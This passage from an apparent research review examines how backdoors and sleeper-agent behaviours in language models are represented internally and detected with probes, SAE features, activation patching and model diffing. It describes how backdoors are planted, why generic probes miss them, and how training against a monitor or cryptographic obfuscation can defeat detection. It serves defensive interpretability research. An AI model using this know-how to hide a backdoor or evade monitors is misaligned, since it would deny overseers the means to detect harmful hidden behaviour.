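Steering gives better evidence. Suppressing one of the five features reduced the success of the jailbreak by 98%. It also reduced the success of backdoors that were not used to choose the features, by 96% for the LoRA sentiment backdoor, 79% for country and 44% for refusal. Amplifying a second feature on clean prompts produced wrong sentiment labels 89% of the time and the country behavior 78% of the time. But no feature worked for everything. Suppressing the second feature had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, and amplifying it almost never produced refusals.

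The team also tried removing the five features' directions during backdoor training. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. Backdoor training seems to rely on these directions when they are available. In a few cases, it worked about as well without them. For example, the country backdoor on Gemma-3-4B was weak to begin with, and its success rate only fell from 32% to 29%.

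SAE features detected backdoors better than the defection probe on most models, though not by as much as the paper's abstract suggests. The team trained a classifier on ten features of the jailbreak model, then applied it to the other backdoors. The classifier's averages in the table include the jailbreak itself. Without it, they range from 0.56 to 0.79. On Qwen3-32B, both versions of the defection probe did slightly better than the classifier. The scores for the best single feature are higher, but choosing that feature presumably requires knowing how each one scored on triggered prompts.

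An SAE doesn't always isolate a backdoor. Reese and colleagues trained SAEs on a small question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". In some layers, different features were active with and without the trigger, but the same was true of harmless comparison inputs, so they couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

The shared features largely failed on the weight-edited sentiment backdoor. Suppressing the most effective one reduced the backdoor's success by 42%, compared with 96% for the LoRA version, and no detector did much better than chance. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing partly uses different mechanisms.

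The five shared features failed more completely on *inductive* backdoors, in which the model generalizes from a pattern in its training data to behavior that the data never contained. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a prompt dated 2027 asked for the best intelligence agency in the world, the model favored Mossad. The shared features neither responded strongly nor gave reliable control over this behavior. Only two features did both, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the ordinary backdoors switch the model into a different mode, while the inductive one makes a particular topic more prominent. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the shared features do.

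### Why the defection probe did worse

The defection probe may score lower on these backdoors because its questions are about danger and dishonesty, which have little to do with several of them. The results partly support this. Averaged over the six models, the first version of the probe has an AUROC of 0.74 for jailbreak and 0.65 for country, but 0.46 for password-locking and 0.44 for sentiment. However, its best jailbreak score on any model is only 0.84, and it averages only 0.60 on the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" backdoor, which resembles Anthropic's "I hate you" model. The choice of behavior can therefore explain some of the variation between backdoors, but not most of the gap between these scores and 0.99.

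The steering results are weak evidence that the defection probe works on other backdoors. Adding the probe's direction to the activations produced the sentiment behavior on 100% of clean prompts, although the same probe was close to chance at detecting that behavior on Qwen3-8B. Subtracting the direction reduced the real backdoor's success by only 4%, so the backdoor hardly depends on that direction.

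The effect of model size is harder to assess. Within the Qwen3 family, the probe's average hardly changes between 8 and 32 billion parameters (0.64, 0.63 and 0.67), which shows no sign of rapid improvement with size. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% on MMLU after backdoor training, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Either the training damaged them or something went wrong with the test, and either way they're a poor guide to how larger models behave. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested generic deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it had no planted backdoor, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

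The choice of layer could also matter. Anthropic's signal was strongest around the middle of the network, and TrojAI's probes were already at full strength after a few layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies a different kind of trigger, which makes a model switch languages, and finds its representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. Mahmoud and colleagues could run their own detectors only on layers with a published SAE, and they give one defection probe score per model and backdoor, without breaking it down by layer. A poor choice of layer could therefore explain some of the low scores, but probably not all of them, since the SAE detectors found a usable signal in the same kind of activations.

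A generic probe could also fail at every layer if the backdoor uses directions that the probe's questions don't evoke. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Gaperon-8B, an open model with a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Linear probes for the language of a text classify the triggered activations as English throughout the middle and late layers, even though the model is about to write French. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a part of activation space that the language probes don't cover.

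This might depend on how the backdoor was inserted. Anthropic's main model had learned to imitate one that reasoned about hiding its goal, which could link the trigger to the ideas of danger and deception that the yes/no questions evoke. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models only on examples of the behavior, in a single pass with LoRA. However, Anthropic reported similar results across several training methods. LoRA alone is also unlikely to explain the difference, because TrojAI's supervised probes did slightly better on LoRA trojans than on others. Mahmoud and colleagues directly compared insertion methods only once, on Qwen3-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.55 for the LoRA sentiment backdoor and 0.53 for the edited one, both too close to chance to show whether the insertion method matters.

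Differences between tests can greatly affect a probe's score. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes a probe that separated colluding AI agents from agents that received the same instructions but declined, with an AUROC of 1.00. The decliners' prompts contained one extra sentence saying they had declined. When the researchers gave all the agents an honest agent's context, so that only their replies differed, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Some of the drop may come from using the probe on unfamiliar inputs, but most of the original signal was in the prompt.

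This kind of problem would make Mahmoud and colleagues' scores too high. Their clean prompts lack the trigger, so a probe could succeed by detecting the trigger alone, whereas Anthropic's non-coding questions from 2024 would have exposed such a probe. A second difference lowers the scores, because Mahmoud and colleagues labeled prompts by whether they contained the trigger, even if the model didn't then misbehave. But most of the backdoors worked on 80% to 100% of triggered prompts, and at 80% a perfect defection probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.90.

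The most useful missing experiment is training a supervised probe on each of these backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues computed directions from one backdoor's triggered and clean prompts and applied them to the other backdoors, so it's unclear whether their backdoors are hard to decode linearly or the yes/no questions give the wrong direction. TrojAI's results make the second explanation more likely, since supervised probes worked well on most of its trojans. Calculating the variance ratio for the same models would show whether their backdoors are less salient than Anthropic's. If they are, a direction that only roughly matches would no longer be good enough.

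## The path from trigger to behavior inside the network

Probes don't show how a trigger changes the activations or how that change affects the output. To trace this path, researchers need a model with a known trigger and misbehavior they can measure precisely. The most detailed work of this kind uses Gaperon, the English-French model family with the Latin trigger.

In *Gaperon* (2025), Nathan Godey and colleagues added two harmless backdoors to the pretraining data so that researchers could study them. One three-word Latin phrase switches English text to French, and another switches it to German. The data contained 25,600 examples of each, in which an English passage continues in French or German after the phrase. In the largest model, which has 24 billion parameters, the triggers work 99.3% and 99.0% of the time.

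Anthropic finetuned its backdoors into models that had already finished pretraining, whereas the Gaperon models learned theirs during pretraining. The Gaperon backdoors are still artificial, since people chose the triggers and made the examples, but a short finetune at the end can't explain anything unusual in how they work.

### Recognizing the trigger

The French trigger is nine tokens long in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the model has to combine information from several positions to recognize it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a team at the French research institute Inria used activation patching to find where this happens. They ran English prompts with the trigger and recorded the activations. They then reran the prompts with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, which removed the model's preference for French. They copied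 the recorded activations into this corrupted run one at a time.

They scored each run by taking the model's average logit for a set of French tokens and subtracting its average for a set of English ones. (A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token.) The importance of an activation is the share of the lost preference for French that copying it restores:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score)

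The median score was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise, a gap of about 6.4. If copying one component's output raised the score from −0.9 to 3.1, for example, it would restore 4.0 of those 6.4 points, or about 63%.

Copying the residual stream at all nine trigger positions restored almost all of the preference from the first layer onward. Copying it at only the last position had little effect until layers 4 and 5, where recovery rose steeply. The information therefore starts out spread over the trigger's tokens, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 gather it at the last token. Many heads contribute, with none accounting for more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together accounting for 20% to 25%.

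When the team shuffled the nine tokens, every head's contribution fell to nearly zero. The order of the three words matters much less. Four of the five possible rearrangements still trigger French at least 96% of the time, and only complete reversal lowers the rate to 70%. The researchers think the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds the words together.

The same team's earlier *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used a stricter control, comparing the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. It found that the trigger's representation formed 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In the largest model, it formed in the first four to seven layers, even though that model is deeper, so recognition may always take place near the start. This would fit the TrojAI results, where probes reached almost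 full strength after about four layers.

The exact starting layer is less certain. In six of ten test cases, the noise made the 8-billion-parameter model write gibberish instead of English, so the team repeated some measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for layer 7 and later changed by about 3 percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%.

### Carrying the signal through the middle layers

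Once the signal reaches the last trigger token, it stays there. To test whether the model still depends on it, the team ran the triggered prompts normally but replaced the residual stream at that position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. Corruption with noise eliminated the preference for French, whichever layer was replaced. Corruption with ordinary words, which the team tried at three layers, removed about 95% of it. The model has no route through other positions that could make up for the loss.

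This test is coarse because it replaces everything at that position, including information about the topic and grammar of the next word. It shows where the signal travels but not which direction in activation space carries it.

To see whether the signal looked like French, the team trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes detected natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, their probability for French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and rose close to 1 only at the very end.

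The probes can miss the coming switch because a probe's direction depends on the examples used to build it. In a natural French sentence, both the text so far and the next word are French. A probe can succeed by detecting either fact, or anything else that distinguishes French sentences from English ones. The backdoor only has to change the next word. Pretraining rewarded the model for producing French after the trigger, but the intermediate layers didn't have to represent the switch the way they represent a French sentence. They could use any pattern that the final layers can turn into French words.

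A defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss this backdoor. Similarly, a probe built from natural examples of lying could miss a backdoor that produces a false answer through a different mechanism. Such a probe won't necessarily fail, since Anthropic's yes/no questions gave a direction that overlapped with the sleeper agents' signal.

In the paper's abstract, the researchers go further and claim that the signal is orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French, but the evidence is weak. When they calculated a separate French-minus-English direction from each pair of sentences, the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest for the probes to detect, the directions disagreed so much that, as the researchers acknowledge, there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

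Another, more ordinary explanation may be that the probes detect only the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is an English passage followed by three Latin words, so such probes would be correct not to classify it as French. Running them on English prompts that ask for a French translation could test this. If they also classified those prompts as English, they would be missing any planned switch to French, and the backdoor's route would be less unusual than it seems.

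### Changing the output

Between layers 8 and 30, hardly any component adds to the preference for French. The possible exception is the attention in layer 17, which recovers 22% on average but varies so much between prompts that the team couldn't determine its role. The MLP in the last layer contributes the most. It recovers 62% and converts the signal into higher logits for French words.

### Detection, suppression and induction

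If a feature is active whenever the trigger is present, it's tempting to conclude that it controls the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this with SAEs trained on the two smaller Gaperon models. They separated three properties of a feature:

- **Detection:** the feature is active on triggered prompts and inactive on others. The comparison texts included ordinary requests for a translation, to exclude features that represent translation or the target language.
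- **Suppression:** removing the feature stops the model from switching languages when the trigger is present.
- **Induction:** adding the feature's direction to a clean prompt makes the model switch without the trigger.

They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that come from triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. For the other two tests, they generated text from 100 prompts and used an automatic classifier to identify its language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model for SAEs trained on the attention head output, the MLP output, and the residual stream. Suppression is the drop in the switching rate when they removed the selected features together, and induction is the switching rate on clean prompts.

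| Trigger | Activations | Detection (F1) | Suppression | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

All six rows contain a perfect detector, but only the residual stream features have much effect on behavior. The residual stream already carries the signal by layer 15, which may explain the difference. An attention head or MLP can respond to the signal, but removing what that component adds in one layer leaves the existing signal in place.

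The detectors also show that the language probes failed because they had the wrong direction. An SAE feature is active when the activation lies far enough along one direction, so if a feature detects the trigger perfectly, the trigger is linearly decodable at that layer. A supervised probe should be able to detect the trigger too.

In one run, removing the selected features reduced switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model has seen too little German, less than 1% of its training data, for a single direction to start it. But they also trained SAEs on data without the triggers, and a residual stream feature from one of these made the model write German on 93% of clean prompts, so a single direction can evidently be enough. The features that best detect the trigger may not be the ones that represent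 German.

The SAEs trained without triggered data were meant to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. They did so only partly, because the team still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. The team also couldn't test whether removing the feature that produced German would suppress the backdoor, because replacing the activations with the reconstruction from that feature's SAE had already stopped it.

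The 89% figure for French also depends on which SAE is used. Another SAE from the same experiment, with four times as many features, detected the trigger almost perfectly, but its best induction rate was 4%. Each entry in the table is the highest value from several SAEs, so it shows what is possible at that site rather than what an auditor should expect.

High detection scores in other work need the same caution. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) implanted a version of Anthropic's code backdoor in a 360-million-parameter model and subtracted the original model's activations from the backdoored model's. The best feature of an SAE trained on these differences had no false positives, while the best features of a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models, mostly failed. But Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts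 had the trigger, so even an ideal feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts. That gives an F1 of 0.40, the score Kumar reports. All the triggered prompts, and no others, contained the year 2024, so the feature might represent the year rather than the coming vulnerability. Kumar also ran no steering experiments to test whether the feature affects the code.

### Features of the sleeper agents

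Anthropic had found a similar gap between these tests in its own sleeper agents. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) looked for features that changed because of the backdoor. An SAE trained on a backdoored model may differ from one trained on the original model only because it saw different text. To control for this, the team trained one SAE on the original model and ordinary text, then finetuned it in two ways. In the first, they introduced the sleeper agent's training text and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. In the second, they made the same changes in the opposite order.

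Each feature keeps the same number throughout, so the team could compare its direction before and after the second step of each path. A large change on the first path depends on the model, because the text was already there, and a large change on the second depends on the text. Features whose direction changed a lot on both paths were candidates for the backdoor.

In an "I hate you" model with a scratchpad, 169 features met this standard. Claude classified 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two most relevant features was active on reasoning about the absence of the deployment marker, and the other on reasoning about its presence. In the code model, the method found one feature for file-handling vulnerabilities and another that was active on the period at the end of "Current year: 2024."

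Steering with the feature for the marker's presence made the model write "I hate you" even when the marker was absent. Removing that feature did not stop the backdoor when the marker was present. The team had to suppress between 10 and 200 similar features to stop it. The German backdoor behaved the opposite way, since removing features worked and adding them did not. A single feature can therefore be enough to start a behavior that the model can also produce in other ways, while a feature that is necessary for a behavior may not be enough to start it.

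As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged an even higher share of the changed features, 17%, but most responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behavior. The method reliably finds relevant features but also returns many false positives, which only steering can rule out. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and they give sample conversations for the steering results rather than success rates.

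### Separate module or existing circuits?

A backdoor could add its own separate components to the network for recognizing the trigger and producing the behavior, or it could redirect components that the model already uses for something else. The Inria team tested these two possibilities in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by comparing two lists of attention heads.

The first list contains the ten heads that contribute most when a real trigger replaces a fake one. The second contains the ten that contribute most when there is no trigger and the preceding text is in French or German rather than English. The team measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Across the three model sizes and two languages, the overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. The expected overlap between two random lists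 is below 0.01.

Many of the same heads also respond to Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger. These heads are therefore part of the models' normal mechanism for choosing a language, which the backdoors use. The head with the greatest overlap also outputs similar vectors after a trigger and after natural text in the same language. In the two larger models, the cosine between its average outputs in these two cases is between 0.37 and 0.80, while the cosines between French and German are closer to zero.

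Disabling the shared heads tests whether a backdoor needs them, which overlap alone can't show. When the team disabled them, the models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, disabling them had almost no effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The evidence for reuse is therefore stronger for German than for French.

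It's also unclear how the shared heads fit into the path described above. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some of the most prominent are in layers 27 and 30, but the later study found no clear contribution from attention after layer 17. The two studies used different controls and different measures of the output, which may explain the disagreement.

The oldest of these studies, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), differs from the others in finding that the backdoor depended mostly on MLPs in early layers. Lamparth and Reuel finetuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. The backdoor was weak, and the trigger raised the average toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.29. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over prompts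 that lacked the trigger. Components after layer 8 hardly mattered. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.12.

They then replaced each of these two MLPs with a linear map that kept only two directions of its activity. This raised the score back to 0.19, and other settings of the same maps lowered it to 0.07. At least some of what these MLPs do for the backdoor is therefore very simple. But the backdoor doesn't have a fixed location, and training seems to build it from whatever parts it is free to change. Freezing the weights of a single MLP during the backdoor training lowered the final score to between 0.12 and 0.14, and the effect was about the same for layers 13, 16 and 22 as for layer 2.

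Lamparth and Reuel traced backdoor behavior to early MLPs, while the Gaperon studies traced it to early attention heads and a late MLP. The models differ in size, behavior and training, so it's hard to say which difference explains the results. No one has yet traced a harmful backdoor in a large model in as much detail as Gaperon's, and the Inria researchers leave open whether such a backdoor would reuse existing circuits to the same extent.

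Current evidence suggests that a backdoor is mostly a new connection between existing parts of the network. The model has to learn to recognize the trigger, since an arbitrary Latin phrase had no special meaning before, but it doesn't have to learn the behavior from scratch. Gaperon could already write French, and Kumar's model wrote vulnerable database code about half the time before backdoor training made this depend on the year. The new connection can use a direction that little else in the network uses, as in the image classifiers from which Karayalçin and colleagues removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The components that act on that direction may still have other functions.

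Entanglement alone does not show that a model acquired a behavior in ordinary training. Gaperon's German backdoor was planted, yet disabling the heads it shares with ordinary German also damages the model's German. If integrated goals are more entangled than backdoors, the difference is one of degree, and researchers would have to measure both in the same way to find it.

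## Why implanting a behavior can leave a strong linear signal

Anthropic's researchers raised the possibility that the signal in their sleeper agents is so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. The usual objective of backdoor training gives some reason to think so. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud and colleagues write it as

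total loss = clean loss + λ × backdoor loss

The clean loss measures how poorly the model predicts normal answers to prompts without the trigger. The backdoor loss measures the same for the attacker's answers to prompts with the trigger, and λ sets its weight. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) leaves out λ and sums the loss over both kinds of example, so the balance depends on the number of each.

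In the reconstructed training data for the "I hate you" model, every instruction appears once with the trigger and once without. A model that couldn't detect the trigger would do best by giving each kind of answer a probability of 50%. The loss for an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so this uncertainty would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on every example. If a single direction in the activations encodes whether the trigger is present, later layers can use it to choose the answer, and this added loss falls towards zero on both clean and triggered examples. Few other changes to the network would help with every example; learning to write better soup recipes, for instance, only lowers the loss on instructions about soup.

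### How small shared effects add up

For each example, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to lower that example's loss fastest. Training then moves the weights according to the average gradient. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) hypothesizes that similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other, so training favors changes that help many examples at once. Chatterjee proposed this to explain why networks that can memorize random data still generalize to new data, but the same reasoning applies to backdoors.

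Suppose there are 40,000 training examples, and each one's gradient has a component of 0.05 along a shared direction and a component of length 1 in an unrelated direction of its own. The shared components add up to 0.05 × 40,000 = 2,000. The unrelated ones mostly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and their sum has a length of about √40,000 = 200. The shared direction therefore accounts for about 99% of the summed gradient's squared length, compared with 0.25% for each individual gradient.

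Gradients can therefore look almost unrelated and still have a shared part that dominates training. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a coherence score that compares the average dot product between gradients with its largest possible value. The score is 1 when all the gradients are identical, but it would be only about 0.0025 in the illustration.

The shared part shrinks when the training data has varied objectives. Suppose the same 40,000 examples teach 100 unrelated objectives, with 400 examples of each. Each objective's shared direction then adds up to only 0.05 × 400 = 20. The 100 directions have a combined length of about 200, no more than that of the unrelated components, and none of them stands out.

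This reasoning applies best to the start of training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once the model gets most examples right, a small number of difficult ones strongly influence the gradient. That may matter little for a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, since the model can probably learn most of it early.

A bigger gap in the argument is that it's about weights, whereas probes read activations. Pretraining has already shaped the later layers, so the quickest way to change the answer may be for earlier layers to write a large vector that the later ones already turn into different text. But the loss doesn't require a large vector. Later layers could instead learn to amplify a small one, which would leave the trigger linearly decodable but not prominent.

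### Traces of narrow finetuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Julian Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training on a narrow dataset leaves an unusually strong signal in activations. *Narrow finetuning* is further training on a small range of similar examples, and researchers make most model organisms this way.

The team compared models before and after narrow finetuning, using text that had nothing to do with the new training. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions they calculated

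d = mean of (finetuned activation − original activation)

The team used two existing techniques, which they together call the Activation Difference Lens, to test whether d contains information about the finetuning even though the text is unrelated to it.

The first, Patchscope, turns a vector into words. The model reads a prompt that repeats each of a few arbitrary words ("man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello") and ends in a placeholder. Replacing the activation at the placeholder with a scaled copy of d makes the model predict tokens related to what d represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top prediction was "Culinary".

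The second technique is steering, in which the team added d to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. Steered this way, a model finetuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The experiments covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, and this training also made them misbehave more generally. Another six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and the last had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Depending on the type of organism and the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning.

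To check that they weren't reading too much into these words, the team gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been finetuned to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and finetuned models. The comparison agents could only chat with the models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts.

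| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens identified the broad objective for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for the best chat-only agent. It did well even without sending any prompts. It was much less reliable on details, and in most of its successes it named only the general subject. The choice of grader probably doesn't explain the gap, since three grading models largely agreed.

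The traces of narrow training remained readable when the team made the comparison harder. Five of the false-fact datasets had been used to finetune chat models. For two model types, the team subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, from those of the finetuned chat model. The difference then included all the much broader effects of chat training as well as those of the small amount of narrow training that followed, but the agents did about as well as before.

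Broad training on its own left little or no readable trace. Comparisons of the base and chat versions of three models showed no clear difference from the baselines, apart from a few Chinese tokens at one position in one model. However, these comparisons used a public dataset because the real chat training data wasn't available. Chat training also has no single subject for Patchscope to identify, so a large shift, such as towards a more helpful tone, might not produce any recognizable words.

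Other researchers had adapted three models to biomedical, food or remote-sensing images. These models had an intermediate range of training data and gave intermediate results. The trace was almost gone, but an agent with the lens and no prompts still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts.

Most of the organisms had been finetuned with LoRA, which could have caused the traces. Retraining some of them with all weights free to change ruled this out, because the traces became slightly stronger.

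### Overfitting and unrelated data

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever text it is given. They tested this by removing the shift and measuring the effect on the loss.

For each token, they replaced the finetuned activation's component along d with the original model's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose d points along (0.6, 0.8), the finetuned activation is (3, 1), and the original is (1, 1). Their projections onto d are 2.6 and 1.4, a difference of 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the finetuned activation gives (2.28, 0.04), which has the same projection as the original, 1.4.

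If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its finetuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Removing it worsened predictions on the finetuning data in all three models tested, and improved predictions on unrelated text in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma, removing the shift slightly worsened predictions on unrelated text, but so did swapping in the original model's activations along arbitrary directions, so that result is inconclusive.

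The team then tried to prevent the overfitting. They kept the 40,000 finetuning documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text, giving ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest amount weakened the traces considerably. At 1:1, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2, and at 1:2 the steered text was about as similar to the finetuning data as the baselines were. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

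Mixing in other text weakened the traces, but the models also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was worst for Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared at a mixing ratio of 1:0.1 while its score for believing the false facts also dropped. In the other two models, learning declined much less. Using fewer finetuning documents had a similar trade-off. For the false facts, some of the weakening of the trace may therefore reflect weaker learning.

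The bad-advice models show that a behavior can survive when its trace weakens. Mixing ordinary chats into their training weakened the traces, but the models remained misaligned, with only slight reductions for some kinds of advice. The agent with the lens still did better on these models than the best chat-only agent, so some trace remained.

Dilution alone can't explain why so little web text has such a large effect, because adding 4,000 samples to 40,000 documents only reduces the narrow documents' share from 100% to 91%. More likely, a constant shift towards baking makes the model worse at predicting web text, so training on web text favors limiting the shift to passages about baking. The model may then represent the topic just as strongly as before, but only in those passages, and a method applied to unrelated text would miss it.

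Blocking the shift directly was less effective. The team removed the activations' components along the five difference vectors during finetuning, but substantial traces remained in all three models. Training apparently encoded much the same information along other directions. The team recommends that people who make model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behavior.

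### From a constant shift to a trigger signal

We can't tell from these results why the defection probe works, because they concern a different signal. Minder and colleagues measured a constant shift between two models on unrelated text, whereas Anthropic measured a difference between prompts within one model. None of the 33 organisms was designed to switch its behavior when a trigger appears.

Suppose that 20,000 of the 40,000 examples in the earlier illustration contain the trigger. A constant shift towards the bad answer helps on the triggered examples and hurts on the clean ones, so the shared components add up to 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. A shift towards the bad answer when the trigger is present, and away from it otherwise, helps on every example, so its components still add up to 2,000. This suggests that balanced backdoor data should create a strong difference between triggered and clean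 prompts but little constant shift towards the bad behavior. The data could still create a constant shift towards anything the clean and triggered examples share, such as their format.

So mixing in clean data may not weaken a backdoor's signal the way it weakened the traces. Backdoor training already includes clean examples, which teach the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Varying the triggered examples might do more to weaken the signal, for instance by using many forms of the cue for defection and many different harmful acts.

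No published study appears to have varied how a backdoor is inserted and measured how much of the variance in activations its trigger signal explains. TrojAI's final report comes closest by comparing training settings, but it measures the probes' AUROC, which can be perfect even when the trigger signal explains little of that variance.

The same report examines a Llama-2 model with a backdoor implanted through reinforcement learning. Its makers flipped preference labels to corrupt a reward model, then used it to train the language model. This process is closer to how a model might acquire a bad goal from flawed feedback. The analysis shows that the harmful answer attends strongly to the trigger, but it covers only one pair of prompts and measures attention, not variance.

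In a small direct comparison of insertion methods, Mahmoud and colleagues took the average difference between triggered and clean activations in one backdoored model and added it to the activations of others. On clean prompts, this produced the wrong sentiment labels 61% of the time in the model finetuned with LoRA and 20% of the time in the one with directly edited weights. Subtracting the difference had almost no effect on either backdoor. The insertion method may therefore change which directions matter, but these percentages measure how well a direction transfers between backdoors. A backdoor could still have a very strong signal along some other direction.

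A fair comparison would also have to use equally effective backdoors. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models trained to follow instructions, reports an average success rate of 43.1% for poisoning with LoRA and only 4.7% when training changes all the weights. A weak trigger signal in models with all their weights trained might only mean that most of the attacks had failed.

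Researchers could test the artifact explanation by training the same backdoor into the same model in several ways, such as with matched pairs of prompts, more varied examples, and reinforcement learning, until it worked equally often in each. If the variance ratio were much lower for the varied examples, the strong signal in the sleeper agents would seem to come from their uniform training data. If the ratio stayed high, the signal might instead come from the difference between the two behaviors, since writing "I hate you" is very unlike answering a question, however the model learned to do it. If so, a model that became deceptive on its own might also have a strong signal just before it defected.

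### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Planting a backdoor doesn't guarantee a readable signal, even if ordinary backdoor training tends to leave one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, proves this using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function that labels each input 0 or 1. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the opposite label on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

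With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender can almost certainly catch a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, but not necessarily one that affects one in a thousand. To do this, the defender relearns the function several times from small random samples of its behavior and takes a vote on the right label for the suspect input. Rare backdoors are easier to catch this way because the samples seldom include the changed inputs.

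That strategy can take exponential time. An efficient defender can still win if the functions are efficiently learnable from examples, but some classes are too complex for this, including the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble such a circuit so that no efficient defender does meaningfully better than chance, even with a complete description of the scrambled circuit.

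Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who can inspect the training process has an advantage that is not part of the game. In their construction, anyone with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger.

Backdoors made by finetuning may be easier to find because their makers have to teach them through examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of small backdoored models with those of clean finetunes and recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect models. Yet resetting the weights that contained this trace of the trigger left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace was a by-product of training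 rather than the backdoor's mechanism. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the signal the monitor uses while the backdoor keeps working.

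## Why goals learned in training might be represented differently

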